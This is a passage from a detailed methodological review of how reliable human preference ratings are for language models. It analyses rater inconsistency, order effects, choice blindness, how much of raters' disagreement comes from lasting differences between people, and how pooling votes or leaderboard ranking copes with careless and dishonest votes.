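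Carelessness could also produce part of the 13-point gap. Careless raters may give scores near the middle of the scale, which lowers their average if attentive raters usually score above 50. For example, if attentive raters averaged 70, careless raters whose scores drifted about two-thirds of the way toward 50 would average 57. But if attentive raters averaged less than 63, drift toward 50 could not account for the whole gap. Li and colleagues drew about 64% of their requests from the middle of the intended range of harm, so attentive raters may not have averaged that high.

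Scores for individual requests would help distinguish drift toward the middle from leniency. Drift should raise scores for harmless requests and lower them for very harmful ones, while leniency should lower almost all scores. An average across all requests combines these effects, and it can't show which half of the raters judged harm correctly.

The detailed results from Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that removing the less consistent raters changes the majority verdict on 11% of requests, rather than the 18.6% they report. Their simulation repeatedly drew five raters for each request and counted the request as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 requests. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 out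 of 150 is 18.7%.

Many of these verdicts were probably already close, because Li and colleagues favored borderline requests. Removing half of the raters at random would also flip some of them. Only flips beyond that number would be evidence that inconsistency matters.

### Reversing the order of two answers

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SAGE to test whether LLM judges change their choices when two answers swap places. SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while a single model wrote all six in the hard version.

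For comparison, Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students judge answers to 50 of the questions. Judgments of the same pair in the two orders conflicted for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard pairs, counting a tie in one order and a winner in the other as a conflict.

Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that nobody could repeat a remembered choice. A conflict could therefore come from the order or from ordinary disagreement between two people, so the results don't show that order decided a third of the students' choices. Measured as inter-rater agreement, the results are 85.5% for easy pairs and 66.8% for hard ones, and the latter is typical of studies that did not test order.

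The comparison with LLM judges has the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent model in the study, contradicted itself on 25% of hard pairs. The students' rate was 33.2%, but that figure comes from comparing different students with one another.

Haste probably doesn't explain the conflicts. Feng and colleagues timed graduate-level researchers on the same kinds of comparison, and the researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes per easy pair and 10.4 minutes per hard pair.

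Feng and colleagues also counted how many judgments would have to change to give a consistent ranking of all six answers. For hard questions, the average was 6.5 out of 30. At least five of these changes are needed to resolve conflicts between the two orders, since 33.2% of the 15 pairs is about five. The rest can arise even if every student has a consistent ranking. Suppose three students rank the answers A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B. If the first student compares A with B, the second B with C, and the third C with A, their combined judgments are that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

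To isolate the effect of order, researchers could compare how often two people agree when they see the answers in the same order with how often they agree when they see them in opposite orders. If agreement were 70% with the same order and 67% with opposite orders, order would account for only three percentage points. A more direct test would have the same person judge the answers twice, with the order swapped the second time.

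Votes on SciArena split almost evenly between answers A and B, which suggests that its voters had no strong overall habit of choosing one side, although some may have favored the left and others the right.

Position can strongly affect which option people choose, even when the options are the same. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and they described nonexistent differences in quality instead.

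### Showing people the answer they rejected

Wu tested whether people notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data. After half of these choices, a new page showed only the chosen answer and asked for an explanation. In four of the 20 comparisons, however, the page showed the rejected answer under a heading stating that the participant had selected it.

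Participants pointed out the switch in only 18 of 200 cases (9%). When the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant chose an answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% overstates how many people failed to notice. Wu counted a switch as detected only if the written explanation mentioned it. Some people may have noticed but assumed there was a technical fault, or not thought it worth reporting. Nine participants who never objected described the switch in a questionnaire afterward. The explanations themselves also suggest that some people remembered their choice:

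| What the explanation referred to | Number of the 200 switches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The switch itself | 18 | 9% |
| The answer the participant had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The rejected answer now on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Raters clearly defended the wrong answer in only 21% of the explanations. More than a third of the explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to classify. Language models first sorted the explanations and Wu then checked them by hand, so some borderline ones could belong in another category.

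A more basic objection is that the switch came after the participant had chosen. In normal data collection, the platform would already have recorded that choice correctly. Someone can make a sensible choice and forget which answer it was by the next page. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well people remember and understand their reasons than of whether the recorded preference was real.

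Wu argues that such switches can also change what people prefer. In earlier experiments, people who accepted a face they had not chosen as their own choice were more likely to choose that face later, and reversing people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote. If the same happened with language model answers, it would suggest that the original preferences were weak. Wu's experiment could test this by showing both answers again after the switch and asking people to choose again. People with a firm preference should return to their original answer.

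The preferences in this study may have been particularly weak. Participants' choices matched the labels in Anthropic's data only 56% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Many comparisons may have offered little reason to prefer either answer. In earlier studies, people noticed only 13% of switches in their choices between faces, but a third to a half of switches in their answers to moral and political questions. People may be more likely to notice a switch when they care about the subject.

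Wu's result is a stronger warning for developers who train models on raters' written explanations or use those explanations to decide which ratings to trust. A plausible explanation is poor evidence that the rater chose an answer for the reason given.

### Telling inattention from absent preference

None of these studies can distinguish a rater who has no preference from one who has a preference but isn't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues propose a thorough version of their checks, in which raters would judge 20–30% of items again after one to two weeks, see some items in two wordings and judge items in varying orders. Researchers would also interview 10 to 20 raters. This would measure instability much better than existing datasets, but it still would not distinguish the two kinds of rater.

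To do that, researchers would have to change how much attention raters pay. Raters could judge the same comparisons in two sessions, two weeks apart. For a random half of the comparisons, they would earn a bonus in both sessions for correctly answering a question about the content, such as which answer recommended seeing a doctor. They would not know the question in advance, so they would have to read both answers carefully. The bonus would not depend on which answer they preferred.

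Two further tests would help identify raters who read carefully but still contradict themselves. After raters choose between answers to their own questions, researchers could sometimes offer them a few cents to receive the other answer instead. Researchers could also change the rating question between sessions, for example from "Which answer is better?" to "Which answer would you rather receive?"

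| | Inattention | No preference | Preference that depends on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for careful reading | Self-agreement rises | Little change | Little change |
| Offering a few cents to switch answers | Most people refuse once they compare the answers | Most people accept | Most people refuse |
| Changing the question | Little further change | Little further change, unless the new wording suggests an answer | Choices shift in a consistent direction |

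With 200 raters and 10 repeated comparisons per rater in each condition, researchers could estimate the effect of the bonus to within about three percentage points. If self-agreement rose from 75% to 90% with the bonus, inattention would explain most of the instability. If it stayed at 75% even though raters answered the content questions correctly, inattention would be an unlikely cause.

The test should also include some comparisons with an obvious winner, such as an answer that follows a simple instruction and one that ignores it, to show how often raters make careless mistakes. If raters picked the worse answer 5% of the time, self-agreement would fall to about 90%, because 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Mistakes at that rate could not explain self-agreement of 75% on ordinary comparisons. But raters may be more careless when the answers are dull or nearly identical, so the bonus would still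 be needed to test whether they had a preference.

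## How much disagreement comes from differences between people

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between raters to differences in taste. Their evidence can't distinguish those differences from individual raters' inconsistency, but having the same people rate the same answers again can roughly separate the two.

### Causes of disagreement in two datasets

Zhang and colleagues released the individual ratings behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets previously published with only combined labels. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons with three to five raters each, including roughly 2,000 that the public version leaves out because raters disagreed too much.

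"Diverging Preferences" calls a comparison "diverging" if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters significantly preferred opposite answers in 11% of comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. If the strength of people's preferences follows a bell-shaped curve, these values imply that two raters would favor the same answer about 59% of the time in MultiPref and 63% in HelpSteer2.

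MultiPref had four raters judge each comparison, and a single dissenter can make a comparison count as diverging. Its 39% divergence rate is therefore not comparable with the rate at which two people disagree. If each rater independently had a 10% chance of picking the less popular answer, two raters would disagree on 18% of comparisons, but four raters would be split on 34%.

Zhang and colleagues report how often each of their ten causes appeared in samples of these comparisons.

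| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Literary taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

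The percentages add up to about 160% because disagreement over one comparison can have several causes. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's data on harmful requests, which probably explains why refusals cause more of the disagreement there.

Three of the researchers independently assigned causes to 50 comparisons from each dataset. Their labels counted as a match only when they listed exactly the same causes, and the kappas were 0.59 and 0.58. That is fairly good agreement for such a strict test, so other readers would probably see many of the same differences between the answers.

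### Why these causes do not establish a difference in taste

We can see how two answers differ without knowing why two people disagreed about them. No one rated the same comparison twice, so a disagreement listed under "length" could come from a rater who wavers between detail and brevity rather than from two people with firm, opposite tastes.

Zhang and colleagues also read only comparisons on which raters had disagreed. Answers to the same prompt often differ in length even when raters agree, and if they do so just as often, the 38% would be weak evidence of what causes disagreement. Sorting a sample of comparisons on which raters agreed into the same categories, without knowing the votes, would provide a baseline.

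The "errors" category covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, which one rater may have missed or forgiven, so it doesn't measure raters' carelessness either. None of the ten categories covers a rater who misread the prompt or pressed the wrong button, because those mistakes don't show up in the answers. The scheme therefore can't show that raters' own mistakes are rare.

### Reward models on divided comparisons

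Reward models favor one answer about as strongly when raters disagree as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 comparisons held back from each dataset. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner. The gap was 1.22 points when raters diverged and 1.34 when they significantly preferred opposite answers. It was 0.86 when most raters called a tie, so the model scored the most divisive comparisons more like clear wins than like ties.

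They then tested whether a small gap between a reward model's scores for two answers could identify the comparisons people disagreed on most. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, standard reward models got between 0.40 and 0.49. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each answer did better, and the best versions reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

An LLM judge also declared a winner about as often when MultiPref's raters disagreed (74% of comparisons) as when they agreed (73%). When raters disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge favored the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

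These results are some evidence against the simplest error explanation. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people disagree most when two answers have nearly equal scores, so the gap between scores should be smallest on divided comparisons. But the definition of "diverging" excludes comparisons on which everyone had at most a slight preference, which are the most likely to have small gaps. The reward models may also have misjudged some answers. Even if the answers appealed to very different tastes, the results would not show whether those tastes belonged to different people or conflicted within each person.

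### Splitting disagreement with a repeat test

Measuring how often people contradict themselves makes it possible to estimate how much disagreement would remain if everyone had the same tastes. If each rater departs from their usual choice with probability e, the flip rate, then

test-retest agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Zhao and colleagues found test-retest agreement of 94% among SciArena's academics, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 3%.

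Now suppose two raters' usual choices differ on a share d of comparisons. When their usual choices are the same, they match as often as one rater matches their own earlier choice. When their usual choices differ, they match only if exactly one of them flips. Writing T for test-retest agreement,

inter-rater agreement = (1 − d) × T + d × (1 − T)

Two SciArena experts agreed 82% of the time, so

0.82 = 0.94 − 0.88d

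and d is about 14%. The experts disagreed on 18% of comparisons. If they had shared the same usual choices, they would still have disagreed on 6%, because of flips. The other 12 points come from differences between them. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the disagreement is difference and one-third is inconsistency.

The same calculation for each field gives a wide range.

| Field | Flip rate | Opposite usual choices | Disagreement from flips | Disagreement from differences |
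|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 3.1% | 13.6% | 6 points | 12 points |
| Healthcare | 4.7% | 4.9% | 9 points | 4 points |
| Humanities and social sciences | 2.0% | 19.6% | 4 points | 18 points |
| Engineering | 3.6% | 12.8% | 7 points | 11 points |
| All | 3.1% | 13.6% | 6 points | 12 points |

With 100 comparisons per field, the figures in the last column have margins of error of about nine points, so the healthcare result is compatible with no difference between experts. The overall figure of 12 points has a margin of about four. Zhao and colleagues matched each voter with a second expert from a similar research background, so two academics chosen at random would probably differ more.

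### How the assumptions affect the split

The calculation assumes that raters choose between two options, that their answers flip independently and at the same rate for everyone, and that they don't remember their first answer.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that the gap between test-retest and inter-rater agreement measures lasting differences between people, even if people have no fixed usual choice and flip at different rates. They also prove that no number of choices can reveal these differences if each anonymous rater is asked only once. Asking the same raters to judge the same items again can reveal them, and a tie option shows how often people decline to pick a winner. They tested their results only on artificial data, but the proofs do not depend on those tests.

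As they point out, people can differ consistently for reasons other than taste. Two people may read the instructions differently, or one may have a preference more often than the other. Suppose each academic chooses at random on 12% of comparisons, a different 12% for each person, and always makes the same choice on the rest. Each would repeat 94% of their choices, as on SciArena. But two such academics with identical tastes would disagree on about 11% of comparisons, because either one might be guessing. Opposed preferences would then explain only 7 of the 18 points of disagreement.

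Real raters probably fall between this extreme and all having the same flip rate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that inconsistency varied continuously from person to person in PluriHarms, the dataset of scores for harmful requests, with no sharp division between consistent and inconsistent raters. However, its measure of inconsistency is also higher for people who distinguish carefully between requests.

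Memory could change this split even more. If the academics remembered their first choice on half of the comparisons and repeated it, they must have chosen the same way on 88% of the rest to reach 94% overall. Flips would then account for 12 points of disagreement and differences between people for only 6, the reverse of the original split. The academics are unlikely to have remembered that many choices after two weeks, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure how many they remembered.

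Flips that affect several raters in the same way would have the opposite effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests working conditions may shift many raters' judgments together. For example, if a long session makes everyone impatient, two tired raters may both choose the shorter answer. They would agree more often than their usual preferences imply, so the calculation would understate how much they differ.

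SciArena also let people vote for a tie or "both bad", so some of the 18 points of disagreement come from comparisons where one expert picked a winner and the other voted for a tie. The weighted kappas allow a rough estimate of how many. If the weighting treats both kinds of tie as halfway between a vote for one answer and a vote for the other, a kappa of 0.76 implies that two experts picked opposite winners on 6% to 8% of comparisons, depending on whether the penalty grows with the size of a disagreement or with its square. For one person choosing twice, the same method gives about 3%. Opposite picks would then account for 3 to 5 points of the 12-point difference between self-agreement and agreement between experts, and the rest would come from experts differing in when they call a tie.

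The estimate of 12 points is therefore better evidence that academics differ in lasting ways than that they want opposite things.

### The split in other studies

Two of the earlier repeat tests also measured agreement between people on the same items, so the same subtraction works for them.

| Raters and task | Total disagreement | From inconsistency | From lasting differences |
|---|---|---|---|
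| Academics comparing answers about research | 18 points | 6 points | 12 points |
| Students comparing translations | about 38 points | about 25 points | about 13 points |
| Crowdworkers labeling disputed texts | 33.3 points | 25.8 points | 7.5 points |

Most of the disagreement among the students and among the crowdworkers comes from raters contradicting themselves. The disputed texts probably made the crowdworkers less consistent, while the students may have remembered some translations, which would make them look more consistent than they were. The main difference between the academics and the other two groups is that the academics rarely contradicted themselves. Lasting differences between people account for a similar amount of disagreement among academics and students.

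No such test exists for the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied. If MultiPref's raters favor the same answer about 59% of the time, they disagree about 41% of the time. If they were as self-consistent as the academics, inconsistency would account for only 6 of those 41 percentage points, leaving 35 for lasting differences between raters. If they were only as consistent as the chatbot users who repeated 68% of their choices, inconsistency would account for 32 points and lasting differences for 9. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion would be right only in the first case.

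### The disagreement deconvolution

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used flip rates to separate people's stable opinions from their inconsistent labels, so that they could estimate how many people would agree with an automatic decision, such as removing a comment from a website. Comparing the decision with only the majority label ignores the minority, but comparing it with every recorded label lowers its score because of people's slips.

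They call a person's usual choice the "primary label", meaning the one that person would give most often if they could label an item repeatedly, attentively and without remembering earlier answers. The method estimates the flip rate from repeats and then works backward from the recorded labels. With two options, the formula is

share with primary label A = (recorded share of A − e) / (1 − 2e)

If the result falls below zero, they set it to zero.

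Gordon and colleagues' main example is a collection of 1.8 million online comments that people had labeled as toxic or not, including 100,696 repeated labels. Few people had labeled any one comment more than twice, so Gordon and colleagues grouped comments by how divided people were and estimated a flip rate for each group. Among comments that 55% to 60% of people called toxic, people changed their own label 29.1% of the time, which gives a flip rate of 17.6%. If 60% of people call such a comment toxic, the formula estimates that about 65% have "toxic" as their primary label, so the flips had made opinion look more evenly divided than it was.

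For preference ratings, the result depends heavily on how consistent people are. Suppose 80% of raters choose answer A. With the academics' 3% flip rate, about 82% usually prefer A, so nearly all the votes for B come from people who usually prefer B. If raters repeat only 68% of their choices, the flip rate is 20%. The formula gives (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4), or 100%, which means that everyone usually prefers A and all the votes for B are flips.

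To test the method, Gordon and colleagues used 2,662 cases in which someone had labeled the same comment at least three times. They treated the person's most frequent label as their primary label. The estimated flip rate was 11.2%, close to the 10.1% they observed. But when they measured how often people would agree with the majority label, the correction closed only 27% of the gap between the results from single labels and from primary labels.

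One proposed method for datasets with no repeat ratings predicts each person's labels from those of people with similar opinions, and counts wrong predictions as flips. This works poorly for people whose opinions are firm but unusual. On a dataset of ratings for adult content, the method estimated a flip rate of 22.6%, while actual repeat ratings showed 5.4%.

The method also assumes that everyone has a primary label. Someone who chooses at random has none, and at a flip rate of 50% the formula divides by zero. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with people who could accept either label. A fact checker might judge an article differently on different days depending on which passage seems most important. Counting one of these judgments as a mistake would make their opinion look more settled than it is.

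### Models of individual raters

Another way to find lasting differences is to predict what each person will choose. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of models of disagreement, distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. If a model trained on one person's past ratings predicts that person's new ratings better than a model trained on someone else's, the two people differ in a way that persists across items.

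*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind for online comments. The system predicts the opinion of each person who labeled the data, and a website's operators choose a "jury" of those people whose predicted opinions should decide. When practitioners chose more diverse juries, 14% of the decisions changed.

In *TIGER* (2026), two doctoral researchers each rated 2,000 AI-written research ideas, and three language models also gave ratings. For all five raters, a reward model trained on the rater's own scores predicted that rater's preferences better than one trained on another rater's scores. For two of the language models, the advantage over a reward model trained on the third language model's scores was 9.0 and 8.4 percentage points. The result for the two researchers suggests that their tastes differ in a lasting way, but two people are too few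 to show how much researchers usually differ.

Such an advantage can show a lasting difference without repeated ratings. It does not measure the whole difference, because the model may miss some of what is distinctive about a person's taste. If the model predicts someone's choices poorly, that person may be inconsistent or just hard to model.

Some differences between raters, such as how harshly they score, affect the scores they give but not which answer they choose. *PEBS* (2026) argues that a reward model fitted to everyone's ratings describes an average rater who matches no actual person, and it adjusts the model to how each rater uses the scale.

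In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that various language models had chosen for the same sentences. Excluding differences between the models, 29.1% of the variation in scores came from some people scoring higher than others overall, and 22.9% from particular people scoring higher on particular sentences. Neither would affect a person's choice between two models' emojis for the same sentence, because each adds the same amount to both scores. Another 32.6% came from a combination of people's tastes for particular emojis and their inconsistency, which could affect that choice.

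Even so, individual raters strongly influenced the rankings. Removing one of the three could change which model came first, and one model ranged from first to last depending on which rater was removed.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers chose between stories by models that reason at length before answering and stories by models that don't. In 12 of 18 analyses, how often the reasoning model was favored varied more between readers than between pairs of stories. The overall preference for GPT-5 over the older GPT-4o looked almost certain when the researchers accounted only for the choice of stories, but it was no longer statistically significant after they allowed for differences between readers. These differences persisted across many stories, though they could reflect literary taste or a simple habit, such as favoring longer stories.

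Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much raters' lasting tendencies matter when researchers compare two models. They used existing ratings of safety, toxicity and offensiveness, including a set in which all 123 raters had judged the same 350 conversations. From these ratings they repeatedly drew artificial datasets in two ways. One method kept each rater's judgments together, while the other drew judgments separately for each conversation, regardless of who had made them. If raters had no lasting tendencies, the two methods should give similar results.

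In one simulated comparison with 5,000 ratings, Pandita and colleagues found that the probability of seeing a difference as large as the one observed between two equally good models was 1.9% when they ignored rater identity and 4.5% when they kept it. Ignoring identity made the evidence look stronger than it was. This confirms that raters have lasting tendencies, but they may differ in strictness rather than hold opposed views about which conversations are safe. The researchers also did not measure how often people repeat their own judgments.

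### Data that would settle the split

Measuring how much disagreement comes from differences between people requires several raters to judge the same comparisons twice, without knowing which ones are repeats. If raters judge each comparison only once, researchers cannot separate effects such as one rater's lasting preference for a particular answer from random variation, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter on reliability.

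The repeat test with 200 raters described earlier would estimate the average split across a dataset. To find out which comparisons divide people, researchers would need more raters on each one. For example, 100 raters could each judge 40 comparisons twice, with 20 raters for each of 200 comparisons. At three minutes per choice and $25 an hour, those 8,000 choices would cost $10,000.

Twenty raters are enough to distinguish the two extreme explanations of a 50–50 vote. If the raters form two firm camps, nearly all 20 should repeat their choice when asked again. If none has a preference, about ten should repeat it, and the chance of 15 or more doing so is 2%. Intermediate cases would require more raters or more repeats. The 40 repeats per person would also give a rough flip rate for each rater, which would test the assumption that everyone is equally consistent.

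Researchers could then compare the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified with how people behave. If disagreements about length come from taste, people who chose the longer answer should choose it again and tend to choose longer answers in other comparisons. If raters waver between detail and brevity, many of them should choose differently the second time.

Researchers could test whether lasting differences between raters come from reading the question differently by asking half of them which answer is "better" and the other half which answer they would rather receive. If raters in the second group agreed with each other more often than those in the first, but repeated their own earlier choices equally often, some of the differences in the first group probably came from how people interpreted "better".

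Developers could begin with data they already have. Some large datasets contain repeated ratings, either included as attention checks or collected by accident, but finding them requires a persistent identifier for each rater. Pandita and colleagues found few public datasets that include one.

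## Whether pooling many ratings removes the error

Developers usually average several ratings of a comparison, take a majority vote or combine thousands of votes into a leaderboard. An average can be much more reliable than individual ratings because raters' different mistakes partly cancel out. But pooling doesn't remove mistakes that raters share, and it can't produce a right answer where people want different things.

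### How an average becomes reliable

Suppose each rating is the sum of a value that all raters share and an error that is independent between raters. The reliability of a single rating, r, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the shared value. MultiPref's weighted kappa of 0.268 gives a rough estimate of r for that dataset, so about 27% of the variation comes from the shared value and 73% from error. Averaging four ratings leaves the variation from the shared value unchanged and divides the variation from error by four, to about 18. The reliability of the average is therefore 27 / (27 + 18), or about 0.60.

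The Spearman-Brown formula gives the result for any number of raters, k:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.27, averaging the ratings of 11 people raises it to 0.80, and averaging those of 25 people raises it to 0.90. The average of MultiPref's four raters has a reliability of 0.60, so if four new people judged the same comparisons, their averages would correlate with the original ones at only about 0.60.

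The formula treats everything that raters don't share as error, including stable differences in taste. Averaging therefore removes a minority's preferences along with people's mistakes. The formula also treats a bias that every rater has, such as a liking for long answers, as part of the shared value.

### Majority votes

Majority votes improve in a similar way, as long as each rater is more likely than not to pick the better answer. The table shows how often the majority is right if raters choose independently.

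| Each rater is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

Taking a majority vote doesn't help when raters are guessing, and it increases the error when each rater is usually wrong. If 60% of people miss a convincing false claim in an answer, the majority of nine raters will choose the wrong answer more often than a single rater would.

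The first row also assumes that every comparison is equally hard. If raters instead always picked the better answer on 60% of comparisons and guessed on the other 40%, each rater would still be right 80% of the time overall. A majority of any size would also be right 80% of the time, because raters already agree on the easy comparisons and a majority of guesses is right only half the time on the hard ones. Real comparisons probably fall between these cases, so three votes will usually help less than the table suggests.

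In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) used a dataset in which 15 listeners chose between recordings of the same text by different commercial speech synthesis systems. They split the listeners for each pair into random halves, and the majorities in the two halves chose the same recording only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected if everyone guessed. If 70% of listeners had preferred the same recording in every pair, two majorities of seven would have matched about 78% of the time. In another dataset, where many recordings had audible flaws, the majorities matched 81% of the time.

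When 15 people choose between two answers, one answer always wins the vote. If all 15 guess, at least 11 will choose the same answer 12% of the time. Users of a dataset that publishes only majority labels can't tell which labels came from guessing.

### Rankings of models

A leaderboard can rank models reliably even if individual votes are unreliable, because it pools thousands of them. Suppose people's usual choices favor model A over model B in 60% of comparisons, but raters go against their usual choice 20% of the time. Model A will then receive 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56% of the votes. This shrinks A's lead from 20 percentage points to 12 but doesn't reverse it. With 10,000 independent votes, the margin of error on A's share is about one point, so A is still clearly ahead.

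Professional translators also agree more when their ratings are pooled than on single items. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had three translators mark the errors in each document's translations by up to 15 systems. They compared the translators' rankings of the systems using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For English to Chinese, tau between two translators averaged 0.29 when they ranked the systems on one document and 0.85 on all the documents they had both judged. Ignoring ties, two translators put a pair of systems in the same order about 65% of the time on one document and 93% of the time overall.

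For English to German, tau rose less, from 0.40 to 0.69. This may be because each group of German translators shared only 25 or 26 documents, while the Chinese groups shared about 90.

User votes on chatbots follow the same pattern. In the image study by Chou and colleagues, users and doctoral students agreed on 72% of single comparisons when ties were left out. Model scores calculated from users' votes correlated at 0.88 with scores calculated from 516 expert labels. The dataset covered 17 models, so each expert score rested on only about 60 judgments. More expert labels might have raised the correlation, but the models ranged from weak open ones to the best commercial ones of the time, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach.

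*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher reliability for a different kind of ranking. The researchers asked people whether an advertisement should appear before a chatbot's answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared two positions at a time for 258 conversations, once with the advertisement labeled as sponsored and once without the label. The researchers split the conversations into random halves, calculated a score for each position from each half, and measured how closely the two sets of scores matched. This split-half reliability was 0.975 for overall preference with the label and 0.966 without it.

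Ai and colleagues warn that these figures are not a ceiling on human performance. The figures are for four average scores, each based on hundreds of choices, and don't measure how often two people would agree about one conversation. That can't be calculated from the dataset, because its 18,576 judgments work out to exactly one per question for each comparison. The best model the researchers tested, which they had trained on similar judgments, predicted which of three options a person chose only 51% of the time with the label and 56% without it.

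The researchers also split the data by conversation rather than by rater, so the same people could have contributed to both halves. Any lasting habits of theirs would have made the halves more alike. Putting different people in each half would better test whether new raters would produce the same scores.

### Careless and dishonest votes

Leaderboards on public sites also include votes from people who are not trying to choose well. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated the effect using 55,000 public Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. They replaced some of the votes with random ones and recalculated the ranks of three models.

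| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places. These shifts look more like chance than a consistent effect of careless voting, since Llama-2-13b fell two places with 5% random votes and then rose above its original rank with 10%. Random votes should pull all the models' scores closer together without favoring any model, so changes in order come mainly from having few votes on closely matched models. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, or fewer than 5,500. Resampling the original votes would show how far the same models move without careless voting. On a leaderboard with millions of votes, the same share of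 random votes should move models much less.

Dishonest votes are different because they all shift the ranking in the same direction, so collecting more votes would not help if the share of dishonest ones stayed the same. In a second simulation, 10% of the votes came from people trying to promote a particular model. Each of the three models rose in the ranking when it was the target: Llama-2-7b from 21st to 17th, Llama-2-13b from 39th to 28th and Mistral-7b from 36th to 29th.

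Sites can't easily remove careless votes by looking for people who disagree with the majority, because careful people disagree too. Zhao, Rush and Goyal asked four computer science undergraduates to judge answers to open-ended questions on five criteria, with unlimited time and the chance to ask for clarification. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27. The researchers suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of models with other people's, since careful users should agree more about models than about single answers. This would work only for users who vote often.

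### Errors that raters share

Averaging removes only independent errors. If the errors of any two raters have correlation c, then k raters are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 raters are worth about 4.8 independent raters, and no number of raters is worth more than five.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, an Apple study of language models used as judges, found that a panel of nine provided only about as much information as two independent judges, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.44 between judges. Adding more judges or combining their votes in cleverer ways did not help. People may make more varied mistakes than language models do, but they can also share rating habits. For example, the less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave lower harm scores on average, and adding more raters like them would not correct the average.

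### Rising standards among voters

Standards can also shift for a whole population at once. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether Chatbot Arena's voters became harder to please between May 2023 and August 2024. They used 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that did not change in that period, such as dated versions that developers keep fixed. Voters did not know which models they were judging. The researchers compared votes on the same pair in different months to separate changes in the verdicts from changes in the models.

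The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs of models received at least 50 votes both in mid-to-late 2023 and in 2024. The share rose for all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The models on the site improved over the period, and an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Even so, voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

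In 2024, the preference between models was much steadier than the share of "both are bad" votes, which rose by about 14 points. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, with a margin of error of about two points over the period. The ranking was less stable in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by up to nine points, though the site had few votes and few models then.

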